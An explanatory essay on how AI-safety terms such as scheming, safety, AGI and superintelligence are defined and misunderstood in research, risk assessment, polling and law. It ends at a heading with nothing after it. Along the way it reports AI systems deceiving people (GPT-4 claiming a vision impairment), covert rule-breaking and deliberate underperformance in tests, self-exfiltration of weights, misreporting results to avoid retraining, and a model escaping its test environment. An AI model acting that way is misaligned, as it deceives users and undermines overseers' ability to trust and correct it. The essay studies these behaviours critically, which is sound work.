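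Misuse without an attack is even harder to classify as a safety or security problem. A criminal might ask a chatbot for a program that steals passwords and get it without using any trick. The criminal intended the harm, so it isn't obviously a safety failure. Nobody tampered with the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations, so it isn't clearly a security failure either. If the criminal had needed a cleverly worded prompt to get past a filter, Lin and colleagues would call it a security matter. But it would be strange to say that a model has no security problem just because it has no filter to get past.

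Using intent to separate safety from security works even less well for "self-attacks", in which an advanced AI attacks the infrastructure that hosts it, because we would first have to know whether an AI can intend anything. Gekker and colleagues make modeling these attacks one of their priorities. Lin and colleagues name hackers, criminal organizations, states and malicious insiders as possible adversaries, and they put misaligned goals under safety. If an AI agent copied its own weights out of a company's servers because of a misaligned goal, the cause would belong to safety, but the defenses, such as strict permissions and isolated machines, would come mostly from security. A company with separate teams for the two would want to decide in advance who was responsible for such attacks.

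### Can a model scheme?

AI safety researchers call a model "scheming" when it covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. Like "deceive" and "blackmail", the word comes from how we talk about people. Some readers will think the model has a hidden plan and understands what it is doing, while others will take the word as shorthand for a pattern of outputs.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, criticize research on scheming in the 2025 paper *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. They think research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes. They recommend more rigorous experiments and don't rule out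 that AI could scheme.

The most famous anecdote concerned Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some American Sign Language. She reportedly saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have been signing about the water in front of her and then the bird. One incident can't show which. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, hoping to show that an ape could form sentences. He changed his mind when he studied the video recordings and found that Nim was often imitating or responding to his teachers' signs.

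In a 2023 test, GPT-4 needed a person to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker it contacted asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The transcript alone doesn't show how often the model would do this, or how much this behavior depended on how the researchers set up the task.

One reply is that we can define such words by behavior, without reference to the mind. Peter Park and colleagues did this in a 2024 survey of AI deception, a year before *Lessons from a Chimp*. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They say explicitly that this doesn't require an AI to have literal beliefs or goals, only a regular pattern of behavior that tends to mislead people.

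This avoids the question about consciousness, but "in pursuit of" still needs defining. A broken satnav that always sends drivers down the wrong road systematically causes false beliefs, but nobody would call it deceptive. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, has a similar problem. It measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking rules and intentionally underperforming in tests, as a stand-in for scheming. Training designed to prevent such actions cut their rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. These rates are based on behavior across many tests, so the complaint about anecdotes doesn't apply. But "secretly" and "intentionally" also describe mental states, and somebody has to decide when they apply to an output.

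An experiment can supply part of the missing meaning by varying the stated consequences for the model. Say researchers ask a model to report its own test results, and tell it in only one of two versions of the task that a bad result will lead to retraining. If the model misreports 10 percent of bad results in both versions, it is probably just unreliable. If it misreports 30 percent when told about retraining and 2 percent when not, its errors depend on the consequences, as a liar's would. Researchers can establish this without taking a view on whether the model has experiences or what they are like. The story about GPT-4 lacks this kind of comparison.

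A behavioral definition with a comparison like this therefore addresses much of the criticism, but it doesn't establish how far the result generalizes. Models learn from text that includes many stories about machines that lie to avoid being switched off, and a test that resembles one of these stories may prompt a model to continue it. Whether that happened matters for predicting what the model will do next, though it makes no difference to a company whose model has just falsified a report. A model that was only continuing a story should stop misreporting once the task no longer looks like one, while a model with a stable tendency to protect itself should carry on. People who hear that a model "schemes" will usually expect it to carry on, but they can't tell whether it will from the 30 percent in a single experiment.

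## Do loose terms make risk assessment worse?

In a risk assessment, someone names the hazards (conditions that could lead to harm), estimates how likely and severe each one is, and decides what to do. An unclear term can cause problems at every step.

For example, one assessor may use "loss of control" only for an AI that permanently escapes its developers, while another also includes an agent that deletes a folder it was told to leave alone. The second assessor is rating a different hazard, and will probably rate it as more likely and less severe. Under a rule such as "stop if loss of control becomes likely", the two would then stop at different times.

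Engineers write down what their risk labels mean, so that a colleague can disagree with a rating but is less likely to misread it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, by Heidy Khlaaf, gives the example of a language model whose biased answers harm some groups more than others. The paper rates the severity "critical", which covers injuries to several people, and the likelihood "occasional", which means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

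### The same 10 percent, two totals

Suppose two assessors both think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe once AGI exists. The first uses a loose definition of AGI, which AI has a 60 percent chance of meeting by 2040. The second uses a strict one, with a 15 percent chance. Their totals are:

- First assessor: 0.60 × 0.10 = 6 percent
- Second assessor: 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5 percent

A government that acts on any risk above 5 percent would listen to the first assessor and ignore the second.

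But the two assessors may not disagree about anything. If every system that meets the strict definition also meets the loose one, there is a 45 percent chance that by 2040 AI will meet only the loose one. The first assessor counts catastrophes in those futures and the second leaves them out. If the chance of catastrophe in those futures is 10 percent, they add 4.5 percentage points, which is the whole gap. So 1.5 percent may be a correct answer to a narrower question, but a minister would be wrong to read it as the total risk from AI. Averaging the two totals gives 3.75 percent, which doesn't answer either question.

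The second assessor might also think that a system meeting the strict definition would be more dangerous, and put the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent. The total would then also be 6 percent (0.15 × 0.40), and the different definitions would cause no error until someone combined figures from the two reports. A reader who multiplied the 60 percent from one by the 40 percent from the other would get 24 percent, four times either assessor's estimate.

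### When "safe" means "does what we intended"

Khlaaf thinks AI researchers often make mistakes when identifying hazards, the first step of a risk assessment, because they treat safety as alignment with human goals and values. Systems engineers call a statement of what people want from a system a requirement, and use safety to mean preventing the system from harming people, property or the environment, even when it does what its designers wanted.

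A self-driving car might be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. It could do this by swerving in front of a cyclist. Khlaaf pairs the requirement with a safety rule that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user speed up, slow down or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared. An assessor who checked only whether the car reached the correct lane would have no reason to write this rule.

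An alignment researcher could reply that the designers also intended the car not to endanger cyclists, so a car that endangers them is misaligned. That's a fair use of the word, but somebody still has to think of the cyclists in advance, and "do what we intended" doesn't identify the ways the car could hurt people. Khlaaf argues that even a system that pursues its designers' goals needs a separate search for hazards.

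In cybersecurity, "red teaming" means staging an attack to test whether an organization can detect and respond to a real one. AI companies use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs. A bank that hears a supplier has red-teamed its chatbot might conclude that the supplier can withstand an attack, even though nobody has tested that.

Khlaaf made this argument in March 2023 from definitions and reasoning. It includes no case in which a developer missed a hazard because of the word "safety", so the harm it describes is plausible rather than observed. Better terms would also leave much of risk assessment unsolved. Khlaaf concedes that nobody can yet measure how often AI models will fail the way engineers can measure hardware failures. A general-purpose model also has too many possible uses to assess them all, so Khlaaf wants developers to specify the conditions in which a system is supposed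 to work.

### What counts as an incident

Assessors often estimate a risk's likelihood by counting past events, so their estimates depend on which events they count. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, spent more than 18 months on definitions for this purpose. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

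Under these definitions, a near miss is a hazard. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. If there were 40 harmful events and 160 near misses in a year, the total would be 40 incidents if near misses were counted as hazards and 200 if they were counted as incidents.

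The OECD also runs a monitor that counts incidents and hazards in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models label events and the articles about them as incidents, hazards or unrelated. If the articles about an event get different labels, the event takes the most common one.

One entry in the OECD's monitor, *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development*, covers a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. The monitor labels this a hazard, with the AI-generated explanation that the article focuses on "plausible future harm and risk mitigation". But the bill is an attempt to prevent harm from AI, not an event in which AI might cause it.

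The monitor also counts restrictions on AI as hazards. It classifies OECD's *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) as a hazard because losing access to the model could plausibly weaken South Korea's defenses. An analyst who saw the number of hazards rise might conclude that AI was becoming more dangerous, when governments were only restricting it more.

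A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), concerns another proposed law. It is labeled an incident because the article describes an OpenAI model escaping its test environment and hacking into another platform, which the explanation calls "a direct harm scenario". The entry on the Sanders bill mentions what seems to be the same breach but says its article reports no actual harm.

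The mistake is partly a software error, since a bill isn't the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. But the definition makes the mistake easy to make, because almost any article about advanced AI describes something that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD warns that the entries don't represent its official views. The entries show inconsistent counting, but showing that this caused harm would require an example of a decision based on the counts.

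A precise definition can miss serious harms too. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response to ten incidents, and looked for gaps in existing laws. The European Union's AI Act covers "serious harm to a person's health" but gives developers no measure of how serious the harm must be. California's SB 53, by their account, sets clear thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall below both thresholds.

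Gomez and colleagues found a related gap in severity scales. Sexualized deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots each scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but never reached 4, the level that counts as severe, because the scale had no good description of distress or lost dignity. It also had no way to add up scores across categories. This is better evidence than a hypothetical example, but the researchers chose the incidents and designed the procedure themselves. Their results show what such rules would miss, but don't show that regulators actually failed to receive reports.

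### Two forecasts, 69 years apart

Nobody can count past cases of AGI, so assessors rely on forecasts. The best-known example of forecasts that don't fit together comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the fall of 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and asked about two milestones:

- **High-level machine intelligence**: Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
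- **Full automation of labor**: For every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so when the first milestone is reached, the second should have been reached too, or be close. But the combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

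The dates are now mostly of historical interest. Between those two surveys, little more than a year apart, the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second moved 48 years earlier. The gap between the dates is still informative, because someone preparing for 2047 would do very different things from someone preparing for 2116.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations isn't really evidence against loose terms, because both milestones came with written definitions. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it. The researchers surveyed answered the question about all occupations after questions about particular ones, such as surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some researchers may also have considered physical work when answering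 one question but not the other.

The wording of the question changed researchers' forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Half the researchers estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 50 percent chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17. The others estimated the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates, and their answers implied a 50 percent chance after 34 years.

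In the survey, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Among researchers asked instead about the same outcome caused by an inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. No researcher saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but an assessor could double the apparent risk by quoting the second question instead of the first. All these results show inconsistency, but not that anybody made a worse decision.

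### What "AGI by 2050" leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), uses a much stricter milestone. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

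Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert put its arrival at 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) put it at 2047. The median expert thought arrival before 2100 was 80 percent likely. A person who held both median expert views would therefore give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and wouldn't reach even odds until some time between 2050 and 2065. The forecasts were for when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which might not be when it first did.

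Even this article describes the milestone more loosely in a footnote, as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". A system that was better than nine out of ten lawyers but worse than the best ones could meet the full definition but not the one in the footnote.

Comparisons between forecasters are often rough. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, charted how several people's predicted dates for AGI had changed, using a single definition based on automating most purely cognitive labor. The company admits that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The chart can still show whether each person's dates moved earlier or later, but it is less useful for comparing one person's date with another's.

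A wording error led the institute behind the LEAP survey to publish a false statistic. It reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030.

Suppose you think rapid progress has a 23 percent chance, and you expect 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it if it doesn't. You should then expect 36 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2), which differs from the 23 percent chance that rapid progress happens. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23 percent measures.

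The institute corrected the text but argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that this was one question out of 18. The error is the clearest harm in any of these surveys, because readers got a wrong figure for something they might use to judge risk. But it was caused by a complicated question and a careless summary, and a glossary of AI terms wouldn't have prevented either.

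### Experts who don't know the words

A term can also fail because the reader has never learned it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. The table shows the share of respondents who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

| Idea | Unfamiliar |
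|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (agents with different goals seek the same things, such as survival) | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI should pursue what we would want if we were wiser) | 77% |

People who knew the terms tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

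That may be true, but the evidence is thin. About 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15 percent is about four people. Knowing instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Roughly ten of the participants were AI safety researchers, who know the terms and are concerned about AI as part of their job, and they could account for much of the pattern. People may also learn the terms because they are already worried.

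Field gave each participant one of four short articles to read, and their opinions barely changed. 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, although only 21 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. So a fair number seem to have had the idea without knowing the term well.

Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21 percent "had heard of" instrumental convergence. The true figure must be higher, because the 63 percent in the table includes people who had heard of it but knew nothing more. The survey measures ignorance of terms, not how loose the terms are, and it doesn't show that either ignorance or looseness made anyone's estimate of risk worse.

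### Words or facts?

Perhaps definitions are a distraction, because experts disagree about what will happen. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk discuss it at length. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the skeptical group gave 0.12 percent. The question didn't depend on a definition of AGI, so agreeing on one wouldn't have brought the estimates together.

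In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers offers a way to check whether a dispute is about words. He starts with a puzzle from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Does the man go around the squirrel? He does if "go around" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and then behind it. Once people know how the man and the squirrel moved, they can only disagree about what "go around" means.

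Many disputes are harder to sort out, so Chalmers proposes a "method of elimination":

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing over. Roughly, settling the new sentence should settle the old one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about facts. If there isn't, it is probably verbal.

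A variation is to replace the word with numbered versions. Our two assessors could call their definitions AGI-1 and AGI-2. If they both give AGI-1 a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and AGI-2 a 15 percent chance, and agree on how dangerous each would be, their dispute is resolved.

The method can fail when a word is so basic that nothing can replace it, which Chalmers thinks is rare. The replacement sentence may also contain an unclear word, so people may have to repeat the process. The philosopher Daniel Cohnitz describes the idea that a dispute is merely verbal if it disappears once people have made "all possible terminological distinctions". In practice, nobody can be sure they have made them all.

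The dispute between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, looks verbal. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied to the essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, and the two sides may simply mean different things by "normal". To test this, we ban the word and see whether they still disagree. According to the reply, the biggest disagreement is over whether AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. "Recursive self-improvement" has several meanings, so we have to ban it too, along with "AGI" and "superintelligence".

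The dispute between the AI 2027 team and the AI as Normal Technology team, Kapoor and Narayanan, is mostly about facts, so new definitions wouldn't settle it. Both teams described their views in a joint Asterisk article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI 2027 team thinks the next decade could bring nanofactories and swarms of machines that collect a star's energy. Kapoor and Narayanan expect gradual, year-on-year economic improvement, as with earlier technologies. If both teams expected gradual growth, or both expected nanofactories, they would presumably agree on whether to call AI normal.

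Precise definitions could still make the dispute over AI timelines easier to settle. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later forecast from the AI 2027 side, uses a milestone at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Both sides could estimate a date for that milestone without first agreeing on what "AGI" means.

Unclear words can also hide a disagreement. According to a summary of the joint article, Kapoor and the other writers agree that AI will mostly be a normal, tool-like technology until "strong AGI" arrives. Both sides could accept that statement but disagree about whether a system that automated most office work would count as strong AGI, and therefore about whether governments should treat it as an ordinary tool.

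## What do non-specialists understand by these terms?

Nearly all Americans have heard of AI, but there is much less evidence about what they think "AGI" or "superintelligence" means. Pollsters usually ask whether people have heard of a technology, how much they feel they know about it, or whether it worries them. People can answer these questions without being able to define the technology's name.

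### What the polls measure

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports on a February survey of 5,119 US adults. Forty-eight percent said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 percent in 2022, and another 48 percent had heard a little. Pew also asked, for the first time, which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29 percent, followed by robots and science fiction at 8 percent, images and videos at 7 percent, and generative AI or large language models at 6 percent. When a politician promises to regulate "AI", some people will therefore think of chatbots and others of robots or science fiction.

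People's opinions of their own knowledge are a weak guide to what they know. In a March survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 45 percent of adults felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI. In April, YouGov asked what "LLM" stands for, and only 34 percent correctly identified it as "large language model", the kind of AI behind chatbots. The figure was 60 percent for Gen Z, 18 percent for Baby Boomers, and 41 percent for people who use AI daily. The two polls questioned different people, so we can't tell how many of those who felt knowledgeable would have answered incorrectly. The question is also a narrow test, since people can understand a technology without knowing what its abbreviation stands for.

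A poll by the research company Public First found that 44 percent of Americans didn't know that leading AI labs were trying to create a superintelligence, and that only 23 percent thought trying was a good idea. Neither figure measures what people thought a superintelligence was. Some of the 23 percent may have been thinking of a better phone assistant. A pollster asking today would also have to account for people who had learned the word from the US government's new name for AI. An open question like Pew's would help, but it would have to be about "superintelligence" itself.

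People can have views about these dangers without knowing terms such as AGI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

### The same system under different names

Calling a system "AI" can change how people judge it. In the first of two experiments in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021), 397 people each saw one of ten terms and rated what it referred to on scales from 1 to 5. "Artificial intelligence" scored 2.39 for humanlike qualities such as having intentions, compared with 1.76 for "computer program". It also scored 4.01 for competence, compared with 3.69 for "machine learning", even though most modern AI is machine learning.

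In the second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. In one version, something evaluated Chris's performance from recordings of customer calls. In the other, it assigned him a machine part to check. The researchers changed only the name of whatever made the decision, and asked how much people trusted it to do the job well, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

| Who or what decides | Trust in evaluating Chris | Trust in assigning his work |
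|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| A sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| An algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| A robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| An automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| A computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

The statistical model was the most trusted machine for evaluating Chris and the least trusted for assigning his work, so the effect of a name depended on the job. The job also mattered more than the name. Trust in "artificial intelligence" differed by about 2.5 points between the two jobs, while the largest gap between two machine names on the same job was about 1.2 points. When the first group compared machines with humans on 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness, the name made no significant difference.

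The choice of word could still change a study's conclusion. An earlier experiment by Min Kyung Lee found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm to assign work and their trust in a manager to do so. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but not with "algorithm", the word Lee had used.

These experiments took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so "AI" probably sounds more familiar now. Most participants were British. Participants knew almost nothing about the system except its name, and the researchers expect that facts about its accuracy would weaken the effect. This lack of information may matter less for "superintelligence", because people who hear the word often get no other information.

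### What drivers infer from "Autopilot"

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, surveyed drivers about names for systems that steer a car and control its speed but still need the driver's attention (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers and asked each of them about two of five names, chosen at random. They didn't tell the drivers which company used each name or what the system could do.

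IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48 percent of people asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its driver assistance system, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. For each of the other names, such as "Super Cruise" and "Traffic Jam Assist", the figure was 33 percent or lower. Six percent thought it would be fine to take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the others.

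The names were a poor guide to how the systems worked. Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Yet people who judged by the names alone were most willing to let go of the wheel when using one of the other four.

Tesla objected, fairly, that the survey didn't represent its owners or people who had used Autopilot. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports on a later survey of people who did use such systems. Users of Autopilot and Super Cruise were more likely than users of Nissan's ProPILOT to take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. This result is harder to interpret because the systems differed in design and marketing as well as in name. Super Cruise commercials, for example, showed drivers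 clapping along to a song.

Tesla's objection is weaker for a word like "superintelligence", since nobody has used a machine that clearly meets Bostrom's definition. The comparison with "Autopilot" is also imperfect, because a driver who misunderstands that term can crash within seconds, while most people who misunderstand "superintelligence" will only have a mistaken opinion. "Safe" and "aligned" are closer to "Autopilot", because someone who hears that an AI agent is "aligned" may let it handle their email or bank account without checking its work.

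Tesla had also explained its term in the user manual, but that doesn't help people who never open it. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, noted that the manual clearly called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", but that the message hadn't reached everybody.

### Climate words that people think they know

Climate scientists have studied public understanding of their vocabulary more closely. For *Public Understanding of Climate Change Terms* (2021), Bruine de Bruin, Rabinovich and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about eight terms from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. Participants rated how easy each term was to understand, from 1 to 5, and explained what they thought it meant.

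"Mitigation", which means reducing climate change, was the hardest at 2.48. Seven people couldn't describe it, and some confused it with mediation. That problem is easy to spot because people know they are struggling. "Adaptation" scored 4.25 and nobody expressed uncertainty about it, but two people thought of books made into films, and many saw adaptation as a natural part of life. The IPCC's example was about island nations investing to protect themselves from floods. "Abrupt change" was the easiest at 4.65, and 18 people correctly said it meant something quick or sudden, but only one connected it with climate or weather.

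Twenty interviews are enough to find misunderstandings, and no new ones came up after the seventeenth interview. But twenty are too few to show how common the misunderstandings are. *Public understanding of climate change terminology in Germany* (Wege, Bruine de Bruin and Kause, 2024) reports how another 24 people understood German translations of the terms.

The American team also suggested plainer wording. Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues (2025) tested that wording on 285 people in *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding*. Half read the IPCC's original sentences and half read reworded ones, in which, for example, "carbon dioxide removal" became "removing carbon dioxide from the air". Participants then defined the terms, and two coders who didn't know which version each person had read marked the answers as wrong, partly correct or correct. The average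 score was 0.54 out of 1 for people who read the original sentences and 0.66 for those who read the reworded ones.

The gain was clearest for "carbon dioxide removal" and "tipping point". For "adaptation", people felt they understood the term better, but their definitions were not significantly better. Some of the improvement may have come from copying, because several of the new sentences put an explanation right beside the term people had to define. The sample was mostly young and highly educated, so the result may not hold for everyone.

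Plain wording can also introduce mistakes. The new sentence described tipping points as places "where it is too late to stop climate change". In the IPCC's sense, a tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system, such as an ice sheet, reorganizes and doesn't simply return to its old state. People could still limit further warming after an ice sheet had passed its tipping point.

In AI safety, "neuromorphic" is probably like "mitigation", because most people will notice they don't know it. "Alignment", "safety" and "control" seem more like "adaptation", because they are everyday words with a specialist meaning. "Superintelligence" may be similar, since people can work out that it means being very intelligent and may not suspect there is more to learn. Similar interviews about AI terms could test this cheaply.

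### When "very likely" comes with a definition

The IPCC also gives fixed meanings to its words for probability. "Very likely" means a chance of more than 90 percent and "very unlikely" means less than 10 percent. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues showed 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Their answers tended to be closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, even when they had its definitions in front of them.

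People's estimates came closer to the official meanings when the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu's team found the same pattern in a larger 2014 study of 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

This applies directly to statements about AI risk. If a company calls a danger "unlikely" and has a figure in mind, it should print the figure beside the word. It applies less well to "superintelligence" or "alignment", which no number can replace. Still, the two ways of supplying the same definition had different effects, which matters for anyone planning to publish a glossary.

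### Do definitions undo the harm done by jargon?

Hillary Shulman and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*. They had 650 American adults read a paragraph about each of three technologies: self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. About half read versions full of jargon and half read plain ones. In the jargon version, for example, the surgical robot worked through "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction", while in the plain version its programming made its movements steadier and more exact (Ohio State News, *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics*, 2020).

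Half of the jargon readers could hover over underlined terms to see definitions. The definitions used the same wording as the plain version, so these readers could get the same information as the plain-version readers.

*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same participants, reports how easy they found the reading. On a seven-point scale, they rated the jargon versions 4.57 and the plain ones 5.27. Offering definitions made no significant difference. Readers of the jargon also felt less interested in science, less well informed about it and less qualified to discuss it. Shulman's explanation is that difficult words signal to people that they don't belong, even when the words are defined.

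The experiment doesn't show that glossaries are useless. It didn't test what participants had understood, so the definitions may have taught them something without making the reading feel easier. Participants also had to look for the definitions, and some may not have bothered. Each three-sentence paragraph contained ten technical terms, far more jargon than in an article that explains "AGI" once.

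Offering people definitions did slightly increase their support for the technologies, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The paper calls its findings on risk and support large, but "large" refers to how much its whole statistical model explained. The effect the paper traces from jargon to difficult reading, then to resistance, and finally to a greater sense of risk is only about 0.1 points.

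The result suggests that defining an AI safety term and then continuing to use it isn't enough for a general audience. Journalists should write "an AI that improves itself" instead of "seed AI" where they can. A glossary may do more good by helping them write such descriptions accurately than by being something readers have to consult. Readers still need definitions of terms they can't avoid, such as those in a bill or a company's announcement, and these should probably be in the text rather than behind a link.

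Jargon can also make poor explanations more satisfying. *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025) discusses nine experiments, with nearly 6,700 participants, in which Francisco Cruz and Tania Lombrozo found this effect. People assumed that the technical words filled gaps in the explanations, even though jargon could make the explanations harder to understand. Some of the explanations were circular, meaning that they assumed what they were supposed to explain. "The model deceived its users because it was misaligned" might satisfy people in the same way. It seems to give a cause, but if "misaligned" only means that the model behaves in ways nobody wanted, the explanation is circular.

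### Not knowing, misunderstanding and disagreeing

Three people might each tell a pollster that superintelligence doesn't worry them. Ana has never heard the word and is guessing. Ben thinks it means a faster chatbot. Carla knows Bostrom's definition but thinks such a machine is centuries away. The pollster would record the same answer for all three, but Ana needs a definition, Ben needs a correction, and Carla needs evidence about timelines.

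Ana needs a short explanation, and she'll probably accept one because she knows she is missing something. A glossary suits her best, if she is interested enough to open it.

Ben is harder to reach, because people don't look up words they think they know. A definition on another page would probably help him no more than Tesla's manual helped drivers who had already decided what "Autopilot" meant. He has to see the explanation without asking for it, and it has to rule out the meaning he has in mind, for example by saying that no chatbot on his phone is the kind of machine in question. His confidence also doesn't show whether he understands a term, because in the study by Reinsberg and colleagues, people were fairly confident about some terms, such as "mitigation", that they didn't understand very well.

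Carla doesn't need a definition. She may be wrong about the timing, but only evidence or argument could show her that, and many experts disagree about it too. The reworded climate sentences improved people's understanding without significantly raising their intention to act sustainably. The short articles in Field's survey of AI experts barely changed their opinions. Safety advocates who expect better definitions to make the public more worried could easily be disappointed. A clearer definition might even make Ana less worried if she had been picturing the Terminator.

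A pollster could tell the three apart by asking what they think "superintelligence" means, giving them all the same description of it, and then asking whether a machine like that would worry them. Ben's answer might change after he hears the description, but Carla's shouldn't.

The categories can overlap, though. In Budescu's 2009 experiment, people's views on climate change affected how they interpreted the probability words. Someone who already thinks AI risk is nonsense may likewise hear "superintelligence" as a marketing term, even after reading its definition.

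## What happens when governments define superintelligence?

Two very different legal meanings of "superintelligence" appeared in Washington in September 2026. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make it a crime to build one. On September 29, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which made "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for AI in general. The bill's meaning is broader than Bostrom's, and the order's is far broader.

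### A new name for an old definition

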